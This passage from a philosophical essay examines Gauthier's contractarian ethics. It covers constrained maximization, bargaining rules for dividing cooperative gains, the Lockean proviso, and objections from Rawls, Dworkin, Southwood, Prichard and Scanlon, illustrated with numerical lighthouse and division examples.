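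It isn't clear who bears the burden of proof. McClennen gives the sceptic a good answer if instrumental rationality means choosing the best plan for one's life and sticking to it, but not if it means choosing the best act still available. Most economists understand it in the second way, as do the Foole and the knave. Someone who abandons every diet when she sees a cake may suspect that practical reason involves more than that. But a resolute dieter benefits from her own persistence, whereas the second owner's persistence now benefits only his partner, unless it affects future dealings. The analogy therefore helps Gauthier less than it first appears to.

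### Assurances and threats

If a rational disposition makes the acts it produces rational, this should be true of threats as well as promises. Gauthier initially accepted this. MacIntosh mentions Gauthier's view that nuclear retaliation can be rational if the intention to retaliate was worth having as a deterrent. But when deterrence fails, retaliation kills a great many people to no purpose, and it is hard to believe that this is rational because the policy was expected to be beneficial.

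In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), Gauthier proposes a test that separates the two. A person should carry out her commitment if she expects to do better by carrying it out than if she had never made it, even if she would do better still by breaking it.

With the original lighthouse numbers, half a year's light is worth 2 to each owner and half a year's oil costs 3. Once his partner has bought her share, the second owner can default and end the year with 2. If he buys his own share, he ends with 4 − 3 = 1. This is less than 2 but more than the 0 he would have had without an agreement, so he should buy the oil. If the price of his share unexpectedly rose to 5, he would end with −1 and could give up the plan.

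Now suppose he threatens to smash the lamp, which he half owns, unless his partner buys all the oil, and she refuses. Carrying out the threat would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so he should back down. Unlike the argument of *Morals by Agreement*, the test explains why someone might reasonably honour an assurance but abandon a failed threat.

Paying the heirs passes the test as long as the merchant can sell the cargo for more than he owes. He is then left with an ordinary profit, and he would have had none if the seller hadn't trusted him. Drinking the toxin also passes the test.

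Its weakness is that it compares keeping the commitment with never having made it. That option is no longer open, because the merchant already has the cargo and must choose between paying and keeping the money. An instrumental reasoner would normally compare the results of those two acts. The sceptic can agree that the merchant is better off than if he had never borrowed, but still not see why this matters now. The test is also less demanding than everyday morality, since most people would think the owner still owed his partner something when the price of oil went up.

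### From maximizing to optimality

By 2013 Gauthier had stopped describing rational cooperators as maximizers. "Twenty-Five On", an essay he wrote 25 years after his book, drops the idea that they constrain their pursuit of utility. A review of *Rational Deliberation*, his selected writings, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as calling the orthodox theory "mistaken" and saying that a theory "based on Pareto-optimality and cooperation" should replace it.

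Gauthier's *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013) compares two similar interactions, only one of which leads maximizing agents to a Pareto-optimal outcome. The lighthouse can illustrate the contrast. If half a year's light were worth 4 to each owner instead of 2, each would buy oil whatever the other did, and both would get 8 − 3 = 5. The invisible hand works here, since no other combination of choices would make one owner better off without making the other worse off. When the light is worth only 2, the same way of choosing leads neither owner to buy oil, and both go without light. Gauthier concludes that rational interaction requires people to carry out an agreed optimal outcome rather than look for the best reply to what others do.

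According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier offers a different account of what makes an action rational and does not mean to add any motive to self-interest. Rational cooperators don't want to miss the benefits of cooperation.

Pareto-optimality alone does not rule out cheating. If one owner buys oil and the other doesn't, they get 0 and 1 respectively, and any change that helped the first would harm the second, so this outcome is also Pareto-optimal. To exclude it, Gauthier needs a rule for sharing the gains and a requirement that people follow that rule even when they could get more by breaking it. The sceptic asks why she should accept that requirement.

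Sugden's work suggests one way to motivate constrained maximization. He describes two footballers on the same team who must each go left or right without communicating. They have a 10 percent chance of scoring if both go left, an 11 percent chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. If each asks only what he should do given what he expects of the other, neither has a conclusive reason to go right, since left is better for anyone who expects his teammate to go left. They can solve the problem at once by asking "What should we do?", because going right together is obviously best.

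Sugden thinks constrained maximization is best understood as a form of this team reasoning. Gauthier confined it to cases like the prisoner's dilemma and left coordination to ordinary maximizing with an additional principle, but Sugden would apply it to both. Joint reasoning does look rational in the footballers' case, but neither player gives up anything by using it, because they want the same outcome. A shipowner who asks what "we" should do gives up 1/3 he could have had, and a sceptic may gladly reason jointly about football but refuse to do so about oil.

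Gauthier's last reply to the Foole makes explicit how far his view is from instrumental rationality. The reply is in an essay first published in 2022 in another volume of his writings. Cohen discusses the essay in *Hobbes & Political Contractarianism*, a review of that volume. Gauthier argues that the Foole "has no conception of cooperation". He holds that people who make a covenant create new reasons, which don't reduce to reasons of advantage and should override self-interest when they deliberate.

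As Cohen points out, the Foole then seems to make no mistake in reasoning. He weighs all the reasons he can see, but fails to see some that others recognize. Cohen compares this to colour-blindness, and adds that the Foole might accuse everyone else of hallucinating. Gauthier had hoped to show the sceptic that she was irrational by a standard she already accepted. On his final view, people who recognize reasons to keep their covenants may pity her, but Cohen warns that pity would be no reason to stop guarding against her.

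## Imagined agreements and fair terms

The merchant at least made an agreement with the seller. Contract theorists mostly ask people to keep agreements they never made, on terms that imagined people would accept in imagined circumstances. Real people may lack the imagined people's reasons for accepting those terms. If the terms are fair, some real people may do worse under them than they would without any agreement.

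### Hume and Dworkin on agreements nobody made

In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), Hume argues that our ancestors' consent does not bind us, and that we do not consent to a government ourselves just by staying in the country. He compares the claim that we do to saying that a man whom sailors carried aboard while he slept has consented to the captain's authority, because he hasn't jumped into the sea. He also argues that real consent would settle less than people suppose. If a man asks why he should obey the government and we answer that he promised to, he can ask why he should keep promises. Hume thinks the answer to both questions is that society could not survive otherwise, so the appeal to a promise is unnecessary.

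Hypothetical agreement avoids the historical difficulty, but it still faces Dworkin's objection that it isn't an agreement at all. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark 2000) quotes this objection at length. Dworkin allows that there must be reasons why someone would have agreed to a rule, and that those reasons may make it fair to enforce the rule against her. If they do, the reasons alone make enforcement fair, and her imagined agreement adds nothing to them.

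In Stark's example, if a woman agrees to pay a man $25 to weed her garden, he has a right to the money when he finishes. If he weeds it without asking and then tells her that she would have agreed, he has no such right, even if he is correct.

Stark thinks this is a good objection to anyone who uses hypothetical consent to justify coercion, but not to moral contractarians. They want to show that a person has reason to follow a moral principle of her own accord, and few people think that the wrongness of injuring others depends on having promised not to. Stark argues that hypothetical consent can still justify political principles, as long as the duty to obey them has another source.

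Stark is probably right that Dworkin's objection does not refute moral contractarianism. But her defence commits contractarians to saying that hypothetical agreement reveals reasons rather than creating them, and the reasons it reveals may not be reasons to comply. The woman's hypothetical agreement is good evidence that she values a weeded garden at more than $25. This gives her a reason to hire the man next time, but not to pay him now. Christopher Morris, whom Stark quotes, makes the related point that hypothetical agreement may determine what morality requires without giving everyone a reason to do it.

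### Sharing the imagined parties' reasons

An imagined agreement gives a real person a reason to comply only if she shares the imagined parties' reasons for following the rule. The sensible knave shares their reasons for wanting the rule to exist, but not their reasons for following it.

In other cases the imagined parties have different concerns from real people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which perfectly rational and informed parties would have no religious beliefs. They would then see no need to protect freedom of worship, and their agreement would be of little use to citizens who disagree about religion. Theorists idealize the parties to remove bias and error, but each idealization makes the parties less like the people they represent.

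Hubin objects to non-tuistic preferences because the imagined parties' reasons can fail to apply to real people, even in ordinary cases. Suppose two shipowners who take no interest in each other agree to share a lamp and to stop buying oil for anyone who defaults. Now suppose the real owners are a sister and brother. She values his gains as much as her own, while he cares only about his own.

With the original lighthouse payoffs, if the brother defaults and the sister keeps buying oil, she gets 0 and he gets 1, which she counts as a total of 1. If she stops, each gets 1/3, which she counts as 2/3. She therefore lacks the imagined owners' reason to punish a defaulter. Her brother can steer by the light from her oil every year without buying any himself, which is the kind of exploitation that worried Dimock.

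A contractarian could say that the sister can learn from the imagined bargain what she could demand if she were less fond of her brother, which may be worth knowing. But the fact that people would have reason to follow a rule if they felt no affection doesn't show that they have reason to follow it when they do.

Rawls and Gauthier exclude envy and spite as irrational, because both make cooperation for mutual advantage impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such feelings are common, so excluding them greatly narrows the theory's scope.

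These differences matter less for rules such as the one against killing, which protects the people someone loves as well as herself, so she has reason to want it whether or not her preferences are non-tuistic. The differences matter more when people have to divide something, because the terms then depend on how much each person wants and what each could get without the other.

### Dividing 100 units

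Suppose A and B can produce 100 units of goods by working together. Without an agreement, A has 60 and B has 0.

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier divides the goods by a rule he calls minimax relative concession. Each person first claims the most she could have without leaving the other worse off than with no agreement. A claims 100. B claims 40, because A would not accept less than 60. They can't both have what they claim, so they must make concessions. Gauthier measures each person's concession as a fraction of the distance between her claim and her no-agreement payoff. If A ends up with *x*, and B with 100 − *x*, the concessions are:

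- A: (100 − *x*)/(100 − 60)
- B: [40 − (100 − *x*)]/(40 − 0), which equals (*x* − 60)/40

The rule selects the division that makes the larger of these fractions as small as possible. If A got 90 and B got 10, A would concede a quarter and B three-quarters. The rule instead gives A 80 and B 20, because each then concedes half, and any other division would make one of them concede more than half.

Each of them gains 20 here, but the rule doesn't always produce equal gains. Suppose B can store only 20 units and has no use for more. Her highest claim is 20, and the rule gives her 13⅓ and A 86⅔, so each concedes a third. John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains, would still give her 20. Under Gauthier's rule, B loses almost 7 units because she can't use more than 20, even though she was never going to get more than that. This loss seems hard to justify to her.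 Gauthier adopted Nash's solution in 1993.

By 2013 Gauthier no longer thought the problem should be framed as a bargain. His later principle, maximin proportionate gain, considers what proportion of her greatest possible gain from cooperation each person receives, and selects the outcome in which the smallest proportion is as large as possible. In the original example A and B could each gain up to 40, so the principle again gives 80 to A and 20 to B. A person's proportionate gain is 1 minus her relative concession, as long as both are measured between the same two points. The change therefore affects only Gauthier's explanation of why rational people would accept the division here, not the division itself.

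Many people would think equal shares fairer, especially if A and B work equally hard. But A would then get 50, which is 10 less than he has without an agreement, so he has no self-interested reason to agree to equal shares or to comply with them. If A's no-agreement payoff were 40, equal shares would leave him 10 better off than no agreement, although Gauthier's rule would give him 70. Even then, he would have a self-interested reason to do his part only if cheating put the arrangement at risk.

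Popular opinion may not consistently favour either division. In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman note that earlier research found widespread egalitarian intuitions. They suggest that whether moral judgments reflect people's bargaining positions depends on whether the logic of bargaining drives the interaction. If so, the same person might accept an 80–20 split between two traders but object to it between two members of a household.

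### Does rationality require equal gains?

Gauthier's rule depends on an assumption called symmetry. If two people stand to gain the same amounts from the same range of possible agreements, symmetry requires that they gain equally. Gauthier thinks this follows from their being equally rational, since neither can expect the other to make a concession that he would refuse himself.

Thrasher (2013) argues in *Uniqueness and Symmetry in Bargaining Theories of Justice* that symmetry is a substantive constraint, not an implication of rationality. Contractarians hoped to show that rules of justice are consistent with rationality, and he thinks relying on symmetry undermines this aim.

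A bargaining model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982 illustrates the difficulty. Two people take turns making offers, and each values a gain less the longer it takes to arrive. Suppose that one round's delay reduces a gain to 90 percent of its value for A and to 80 percent for B. If A makes the first offer, he gets about 71 percent of the 40 units that cooperation adds, so he ends up with 88.6 and B with 11.4. If B makes the first offer, A still gets 85.7. B makes no mistake in reasoning, and she may be impatient because she has nothing else to live on.

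Others have defended such assumptions, including the philosopher Johanna Thoma (cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Thoma argues that contractarians can derive symmetry without moral assumptions once they are clear that they are asking what rational people would agree on if they deliberated about how to organize society. This could justify ignoring accidents of procedure, such as who makes the first offer. It is harder to see how it could justify ignoring B's hunger if hunger is part of the situation in which she has to reach an agreement.

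This dispute concerns only the 40 units that A and B gain by cooperating. Symmetry does not affect the 60 that A already has.

### The Lockean proviso

A may have 60 because he is a good farmer or because he robs B. Suppose each would have 30 if they left each other alone, but A takes B's 30 by force. For simplicity, suppose also that using force doesn't reduce A's own 30.

If *a* and *b* are the no-agreement payoffs, and both people can use everything they get, minimax relative concession gives A a total of 50 + (*a* − *b*)/2. Each unit that A steals adds one to *a* and takes one from *b*, so it raises his final share by a whole unit. He therefore keeps everything he stole:

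| No-agreement payoffs (A, B) | Division under Gauthier's rule | A's gain or loss from equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 0 | 80, 20 | Loses 10 |
| 40, 0 | 70, 30 | Gains 10 |
| 30, 30 | 50, 50 | Gains 20 |

Rawls describes the principle behind such outcomes as "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier wants to avoid these outcomes too. In a passage that Lehning quotes in *Right Constraints?*, Gauthier writes that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position".

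To make the initial position impartial, Gauthier adopts the Lockean proviso. John Locke held that people who take land from the common stock must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier's version forbids people to better themselves through interaction that worsens someone else's situation. A worsens B's situation if he leaves her with less than she would have had in his absence, so he violates the proviso by robbing her but not by refusing to help her. In the robbery case, the bargain has to start from 30 each, and they end up with 50 each. If A has 60 because he farms well and B has 0 because she can't farm, the proviso changes nothing and the division is still 80 and 20.

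Lehning notes that Gauthier treats rights as the basis for the agreement, not its outcome. Some of morality is therefore in place before the bargain starts, and a sceptic will ask why she should accept it. Gauthier answers that people would not comply with an agreement that violated the proviso. He argues for this with a story about masters and slaves, which Dittmer (2010) retells in *Rawlsian Ethical Act Contractarianism*.

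In Gauthier's example, coercing slaves is a burden on their masters, and slavery is worse still for the slaves. The masters could offer them freedom, some rights and some pay in return for working as servants, and both sides would gain. But once the masters had given up their means of coercion, the former slaves would have no reason to keep an agreement they had made only because they were coerced. The masters can foresee this, so they don't make the offer. Gauthier concludes that an agreement will last only if the parties bargain free of coercion.

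In the numerical example, let A be the master and B the slave. A offers B 20 and then dismisses his guards. B accepted because 20 is better than 0, but she can now have 30 by walking away, so she has no self-interested reason to stay.

This part of Gauthier's argument seems sound, but it doesn't show that A has reason to offer B fair terms. B would have reason to stay for anything above 30, and A prefers anything above 60 to keeping her as a slave. If he offers her 35 and keeps 65, both do better than they would otherwise, although the terms are far from the 50 each that the proviso supports. A would lose 10 by giving up slavery for the fair division, so he has no self-interested reason to do so.

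Dittmer's objection is more radical, because he denies that the masters' situation is bad for them. They can hire other people or get some of the slaves to do the whipping, and they may get nearly as much work through threats as through wages. If A could get 95 units by force, for example, he could gain at most 5 from any agreement. Dittmer may underestimate how much people hold back when they work under threat. But how much they hold back is an empirical question, and Gauthier needs coercion to be inefficient enough in every case.

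Dittmer adds that powerful people who disarm can often rearm. If A has probability *c* of regaining control after B leaves, B can expect 30(1 − *c*) from leaving. If *c* is more than 1/3, this is less than the 20 she gets by staying. Gauthier's servants will therefore comply with unfair terms if their former masters have a good enough chance of enslaving them again.

### Would the weaker party refuse?

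Gauthier also relies on narrow compliance. If B will cooperate only on nearly fair terms, and A knows it, A can't get her cooperation by offering her 20.

But B is better off with 20 than with 0. If A can go on using force, he would rather keep 60 than accept 50 from a fair division. B would then lose 20 units by refusing and still not get fair terms. In the previous section's example, by contrast, the exploited shipowner's partner could have gained something from fair terms.

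Gauthier is right that people who accept any terms invite exploitation. If A knows that B prefers any gain to none, he could offer her 1 unit instead of 20, so B has good reason to become someone who refuses very low offers. But self-interest gives her no reason to refuse an offer for being unfair. A will give up to 40 units for her cooperation, so she would do best to be known for refusing anything below 39, and would get nothing if she were known for insisting on 50.

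The opposite can happen when A's alternatives are worse. Suppose he has 40 without an agreement, and acquired it honestly. Gauthier's rule gives B only 30, but if A were sure that she would refuse anything less than 50, he would do better to give her 50 than to have no agreement. A narrowly compliant B would accept about 30, but she would do better if she were more stubborn.

A can also be stubborn. If B knows that A will refuse anything below 80, B does best to accept 20. Gauthier thinks that two equally rational people can't each expect the other to give way, so neither can gain by insisting on more than a fair share. If rationality requires symmetry, this may be a good reason for them to agree on the division that symmetry supports, but it gives someone who already has 60 no reason to settle for 50.

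Critics have also questioned how Gauthier defines narrow compliance. In *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, Koons (1994) proposes what he calls a friendly amendment to resolve a problem that Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found in the definition.

Gauthier's later test, which compares keeping a commitment with never having made it, creates a further problem for his position. A former slave who promised to serve in return for 20 units would have had 0 if she had not promised, so the test seems to require her to go on serving even when she could safely leave. Gauthier could restrict the test to agreements that satisfy the proviso, but then he could no longer defend the proviso by saying that people would not comply with agreements that violate it.

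Real people sometimes refuse bad offers out of resentment. Suppose A and B would each gain 20 by dividing the goods 80 and 20. If B dislikes each unit A gains more than she likes each unit she gains herself, she would rather have no agreement. Her resentment could protect her from exploitation if A knew about it. But Gauthier excludes such feelings from the bargain, so he can't use them to explain why she would refuse.

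### Behind the veil of ignorance

Rawls prevents people from using threats by hiding from them what they could threaten. If A and B had to choose a division before learning which of them would have 60 and which 0, neither could hold out for 80. Each would have an equal chance of being either person, so an equal division and a division of 80 and 20 would both give each an average of 50. Anyone who dislikes risk would choose equal shares.

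Rawls argues that people behind the veil would accept the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Suppose that paying A more makes him work harder, so that A could have 75 and B 55. Rawls's parties would prefer this to 50 each, because the worse-off person gets more. John Harsanyi argues that people behind a veil would instead maximize average utility. If the units measure utility, Harsanyi's parties would prefer 110 for A and 30 for B to 75 and 55, because the average is 70 instead of 65.

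Rawls also measures gains differently. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls measures them from an equal division rather than from what people have now in an unjust society, because past injustices have affected their bargaining power. If A now has 60 and B has nothing, a division of 80 and 20 gives each of them 20 more than they have. But an equal division would give each of them 50, so by Rawls's benchmark A gains 30 at B's expense.

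The veil also helps the theorist by making agreement easier to reach. Without the veil or a bargaining rule, A and B can agree only that any division giving A more than 60 and B more than 0 is better than no agreement, and they will rank those divisions in opposite orders. Behind the veil, the same arguments convince everyone. Gerald Gaus objects that theorists can get a single answer only by leaving out the disagreements that made a contract necessary. He thinks that parties who resemble real people will agree that several possible contracts are better than none, but will disagree about which is best.

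When the veil lifts, A learns he is the one with 60. He chose equal shares because he might have turned out to be B, but he now knows he isn't. He still has a reason to comply if he thinks it would be unfair to take advantage of his position, and Rawls assumes that citizens have a sense of justice that leads them to think this way. A sceptic who asks why she should be moral has not granted that assumption.

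Gauthier wanted to avoid this problem by letting the parties know who they are. But when A's advantage comes from robbery, the proviso and the veil lead to the same division, and A gets 10 units less than he would by continuing to rob B. In both theories, the conditions that make the terms fair give the stronger party a reason not to comply.

### People with nothing to offer or threaten

Some people would have no bargaining power even if nobody had ever robbed or coerced them. Nicholas Southwood's impartiality objection is that Hobbesian contractarians can't explain why morality is equal for everyone, whatever their wealth or power. *Impartial Contractarianism*, a bachelor's thesis, describes the objection and proposes an alternative Hobbesian theory to answer it.

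Suppose C can neither help nor harm A and B. In Gauthier's bargain, people can claim only a share of the gains they help to produce, so C can claim nothing. Gauthier accepts this, and says that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

People who contribute a good deal can be in the same position. Dittmer imagines a woman who works eight hours a day but needs expensive medication and, for the other sixteen hours, constant care. If her work adds 10 units and her care costs 15, the others lose 5 by including her on terms she could live on. She can understand the contract as well as anyone else, but some people can't protect their own interests in a negotiation. Dittmer mentions someone with a severe mental disability who, without an advocate, might agree to dig ditches for $2 an hour.

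C's position would improve if she became dangerous. If she could burn stores worth 10 units, A and B would have reason to give her up to 10 units not to. The proviso forbids this kind of threat, but she gets nothing for giving it up. The proviso may not even protect the few goods she has. Gauthier accepts it because people won't keep agreements made under coercion, but A doesn't need an agreement with C.

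One reply is that A or B may care about C. If B is C's mother, B could insist that any agreement provide for C. But this drops the assumption of non-tuistic preferences, and it makes C's protection depend on having a relative whom other people need. The convention about sick workers described in an earlier section can protect people like C even if they have no such relative, but a convention that excluded them would have been just as stable.

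Dittmer recommends a veil of ignorance instead. Someone who doesn't know whether she will turn out to be severely disabled, or the trustee of someone who can't speak for herself, has reason to choose rules that protect such people. This would improve the terms. But the theorist must first decide whose interests the people behind the veil have to consider. Dittmer includes those of animals, for example, and a theorist who left them out could use the same veil. Since the choice of whom to include comes before the agreement, the agreement can't justify it.

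A contractarian could also say that the contract covers only what cooperators owe one another, and that we owe people like C humanity or charity on other grounds. This sensible position is close to Hume's. But it gives up the claim that all moral norms get their force from agreement among self-interested people, and it leaves the duties that matter most to C without a contractarian explanation.

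## The normativity objection

People who can help or threaten others at least have a place in the contract, and it may well be in their interest to keep its terms. Southwood (2010), in *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality*, argues that this would not explain why they morally ought to. His objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral reasons concern other people, and they apply to a person whatever she wants.
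2. The reasons that contractarians offer concern a person's own interests, and they depend on what she wants.
3. So contractarians do not explain moral reasons, even if they can show that everyone has reason to comply.

Southwood calls contractarianism "Hobbesian contractualism". According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks any account of morality's foundations must be both accurate and explanatory. An accurate account explains why moral reasons have authority and why they are about others, and it gives plausible verdicts about particular acts. He thinks the Hobbesian view is inaccurate, and Bocchiola (2015) quotes his complaint that Hobbesians give an "implausibly personal and partial characterization of the moral point of view". Each party to a Hobbesian contract judges a proposed rule from her own point of view, by what it would do for her.

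### A promise broken in secret

Suppose Ruth promises her neighbour Tom to post his job application in time for a Friday deadline. She goes to the beach instead and posts it on Monday. Tom doesn't get the job and blames the post office, and nobody will ever find out that Ruth posted it late.

Suppose Gauthier is right that a rational person in Ruth's place would have kept the promise to post Tom's application. Suppose also that Ruth forgot to post an application of her own, for a job she badly wanted. She has then acted irrationally twice, and she has good reason to be annoyed with herself about her own application. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection is that contractarians can justify only the same kind of annoyance about her failure to post Tom's. They can explain why she should be angry or disappointed with herself for being irrational, but not why she should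 feel guilt or remorse.

Most people would say that Ruth should feel guilty, tell Tom the truth and apologize. It is hard to see what a contractarian apology would be like. If she told Tom that she was sorry for having pursued her own interests badly, he could fairly reply that this failure concerned her rather than him.

H. A. Prichard's *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912) relies on a similar contrast between folly and wrongdoing. He argues that if hurting other people were wrong because pain is bad, hurting ourselves would be equally wrong. But we think that someone who hurts himself for no reason is acting foolishly, not wrongly.

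Breaking one of Hobbes's laws of nature seems merely foolish. Abizadeh points out in *On Arash Abizadeh*, a reply to critics of his book on Hobbes's ethics, that Hobbes recognized a law of nature requiring temperance as well as laws about how to treat others. All of them rest on a person's own long-term good. If that were their only basis, breaking a covenant would be the same kind of mistake as drinking too much.

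### Motive, duty and authority

Ruth's case gives rise to several complaints, and a reply to one of them may not answer the others.

One complaint is about motive. If Ruth had posted the application only because keeping promises pays, she would have done the right thing for a disappointing reason, like Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because it is good for business. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Anita Superson's argument that Gauthier answers the sceptic who asks why she should be moral, but not the motive sceptic, who is willing to act morally but sees no need to have moral motives.

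Contractarians can find a reply in Prichard's essay. He thinks that someone who pays his bills because he is afraid of the county court has still done what he ought to do, though not in the way he ought to do it. If so, a theory could be right about what people ought to do without giving them an admirable reason for doing it. Motives still matter, partly because they affect what people do when circumstances change, but this is the compliance problem again. Kant's shopkeeper, for example, will presumably start overcharging if he finds a customer who can't count.

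Another complaint is that contractarians leave out the duty that Ruth owes to Tom. Tom could have released her from the promise, and he is the one who deserves an apology. The owner of the café next to his new office has also lost something if he would have bought lunch there every day, but Ruth hasn't wronged her. Prichard explains obligations by relations like the one between Ruth and Tom. For example, we ought to pay a bill because we said or implied that we would pay for what we asked for.

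Kinder motives would not give Ruth a duty to Tom. If she were fond of him, she would be sorry that he didn't get the job, but she would be just as sorry if a storm had delayed the post. So a contractarian who allows the parties to care about one another can answer the complaint about motive, but still has to explain why Ruth owes Tom anything.

Another complaint concerns authority. Hogan (2016), in *Grounding Deliberative Contractualism*, explains that for Southwood moral demands are categorical, so they don't depend on our desires or interests, and binding, so we can't simply disregard them. Ruth would still have her duty to Tom if she stopped wanting anything from her neighbours, whereas she could lose her reason to post her own application if she stopped wanting the job.

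Gauthier can partly answer this complaint, because a constrained maximizer keeps her agreements even when she would gain by breaking them. But she has reason to be constrained only because she wants the benefits of other people's cooperation. A hermit who needs nobody and makes a single promise to a passing traveller has no such reason.

A rule can be categorical in the weak sense that it applies even to people who don't care about it. Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972 that the rules of etiquette are like this. A guest who insults his host has been rude whether or not he minds being rude, but it doesn't follow that he had a reason to be polite. Contractarians can easily say that moral rules apply to everyone in this weak sense, but Southwood wants an explanation of why moral rules give everyone a reason to follow them.

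### Prichard's dilemma

Prichard made much the same objection almost a century before Southwood. He describes a thoughtful person who finds her duties irksome and, like Glaucon, asks for proof that she really ought to do them. Philosophers since Plato have often answered that doing her duty will make her happy. Prichard thinks this answer can't be a proof, because even if it succeeds "it only makes us want to keep" our engagements. If a doctor tells us that a medicine will cure us, we become willing to take it. Likewise, if a philosopher tells Ruth that honesty will make her happy, she may stop hesitating, but she will not recover her sense that she ought to keep her word.

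Prichard also rejects attempts to base duty on the goodness of an act or of its results. He concludes that we don't need a proof. Once Ruth remembers that she promised, she can see directly that she ought to post the application, just as she can see that a three-sided figure must have three angles.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon turned these thoughts into what he called Prichard's dilemma. Rieder explains in *How to Solve Prichard's Dilemma* (2015) that any answer to "why be moral?" must appeal to either a moral or a nonmoral consideration. A moral answer, such as "because it is your duty", is unhelpful because it assumes what the question asks. A nonmoral answer seems to give the wrong kind of reason. If someone asks why she should donate to famine relief, there is something inappropriate about telling her how good it will make her feel.

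Contractarians have to give a nonmoral answer, because the sceptic they want to convince will not accept a moral one. But Rieder denies that this is a true dilemma, since answers can be more or less relevant to morality. "It will make you happy" seems more relevant than "it will exercise your facial muscles". By that standard contractarians do fairly well, because they appeal to rules that benefit everyone. This is closer to morality than a bribe would be, though each party cares about the others' benefit only because it secures their cooperation.

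In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) distinguishes the question of what a person morally ought to do from the question of what reason she has to do it. He thinks Prichard never considers the second question, because Prichard recognizes only one basic sense of "ought".

The distinction gives contractarians a partial defence. They can say that Ruth acted wrongly because she broke a rule that everyone has reason to want, and that her interest explains only why she should care about having done so. This is better than saying that the act was wrong because it was bad for her. But Tom comes into this explanation only as one of the many people who benefit from the rule, even though Ruth's duty was to him in particular.

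### Reasons of the wrong kind

If a demon threatened to torture you unless you admired him, you would have an excellent reason to want to admire him, but he would be no more admirable than before. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind, since it counts in favour of having an attitude without showing that the attitude is fitting. The toxin puzzle depends on a similar gap between a reason to intend to do something and a reason to do it.

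P. F. Strawson argued in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) that the usefulness of blaming people is the wrong sort of basis for blame. Stephen Darwall takes up this point in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). He thinks that when we judge an act wrong, we imply that others may hold the person accountable through attitudes such as indignation, and that she may hold herself accountable by feeling guilty. The usefulness of these attitudes doesn't show that anyone deserves them.

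This is a problem for Gauthier's suggestion that parents teach their children to feel guilty when they exploit others. Guilt may make a child a more attractive partner later in life, so her parents have good reason to encourage it. But the adult Ruth wants to know whether she is in fact guilty of something, and she can't find out by considering how useful the feeling has been to her.

Darwall's argument also applies to what Tom may demand. If posting the application had merely been in Ruth's interest, Tom could have advised her to do it, as a friend might advise her to see a dentist. She wouldn't wrong her friend by not going. But Tom was entitled to insist that she keep her promise, and her own interests don't seem able to give him that authority.

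A sceptic could consistently deny that morality has anything to do with accountability, but Gauthier cannot, because he wants to explain guilt instead of abolishing it.

### Is concern for others built into the contract?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Southwood that Gauthier does take other people's concerns into account, in both the Lockean proviso and the bargaining rule.

This reply misses Southwood's question, which is what reason Ruth has to follow the rule. He does not say that contractarian rules are selfish, and they are not, since a rule that people should keep their promises protects Tom. But Gauthier defends even the proviso by arguing that people will not comply with agreements that violate it. Southwood, in *Contractualism and radical pluralism*, takes this to be part of the proviso's purpose. Someone who accepts bad terms because past injustice left her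 with few options will look for chances to break them undetected. A master who frees his slaves for this reason considers their interests only because they affect his own.

Scanlon's idea of interactive justification makes the difference clearer. In an interactive justification, whether one person has sufficient reason to reject a rule depends on the reasons others have for wanting it. Suppose the rule is that people should do small favours for neighbours who urgently need them. Ruth objects that she would sometimes miss an afternoon at the beach, but her objection looks weak beside Tom's interest in getting a job. If the justification isn't interactive, Tom's interest matters to Ruth only if she happens to care about him or is affected by what he is likely to do. Scanlon says this about Gerald Gaus's theory and adds in a note that it would also be true of Gauthier's.

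Scanlon also thinks that "why be moral?" is a misleading question, because it is addressed only to the person who has to give something up. Moral standards limit what people can demand as well as what they may do, so those who would have benefited from a sacrifice also need a reason to accept that nobody has to make it. Contractarians can offer such a reason to people who gain from the bargain but have little to offer those who gain nothing from it, which is the impartiality objection again.

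### Do Kantians face the same objection?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests that Kantian theories may face the same objection if they appeal to a person's own autonomy as her motive for acting morally. If Ruth kept her promise in order to be a fully autonomous agent, she would still be thinking about herself.

This seems right about someone who appeals to autonomy alone. But most Kantians would say that Ruth should keep her promise because Tom is an end in himself, and that recognizing this is part of being autonomous. Their answer avoids the objection because it is about Tom, but a sceptic who doesn't already believe that Tom's status gives her reasons may find it unhelpful. Scanlon, who is not a contractarian, finds Kant's attempt to derive morality from rational agency unconvincing, and suspects that it appeals to people because the idea of treating others as ends is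 attractive.

The complaint about authority is especially hard for anyone to escape. Southwood's theory bases morality on what people would agree to if they deliberated together with perfect rationality. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that this doesn't make moral demands categorical either. Someone may see herself as a participant in shared deliberation, but she is also a daughter, a citizen and a member of a profession, and Southwood doesn't show that the norms of deliberation must come first when these roles conflict. Scanlon accepts that his account ends in claims about what reasons people have, which he calls "the bedrock (or perhaps I should say the shifting sand)".

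So if contractarians can't show that every possible person has reason to be moral, neither can their rivals. But the rivals' failure doesn't explain what Ruth owes to Tom, which the rivals are better able to explain than contractarians are.

### The liberal individual

In the last chapter of *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier describes what he calls the liberal individual. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, living by contractarian rules shapes this person's moral psychology. She comes to value cooperation for itself.

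If Ruth were like this, she would think about Tom's application and not about her reputation. This answers the complaint about motive, at least for her. It is also realistic, since a child may learn the piano because her parents pay her to practise and end up playing for love, and it would then be wrong to say that she still plays for the money.

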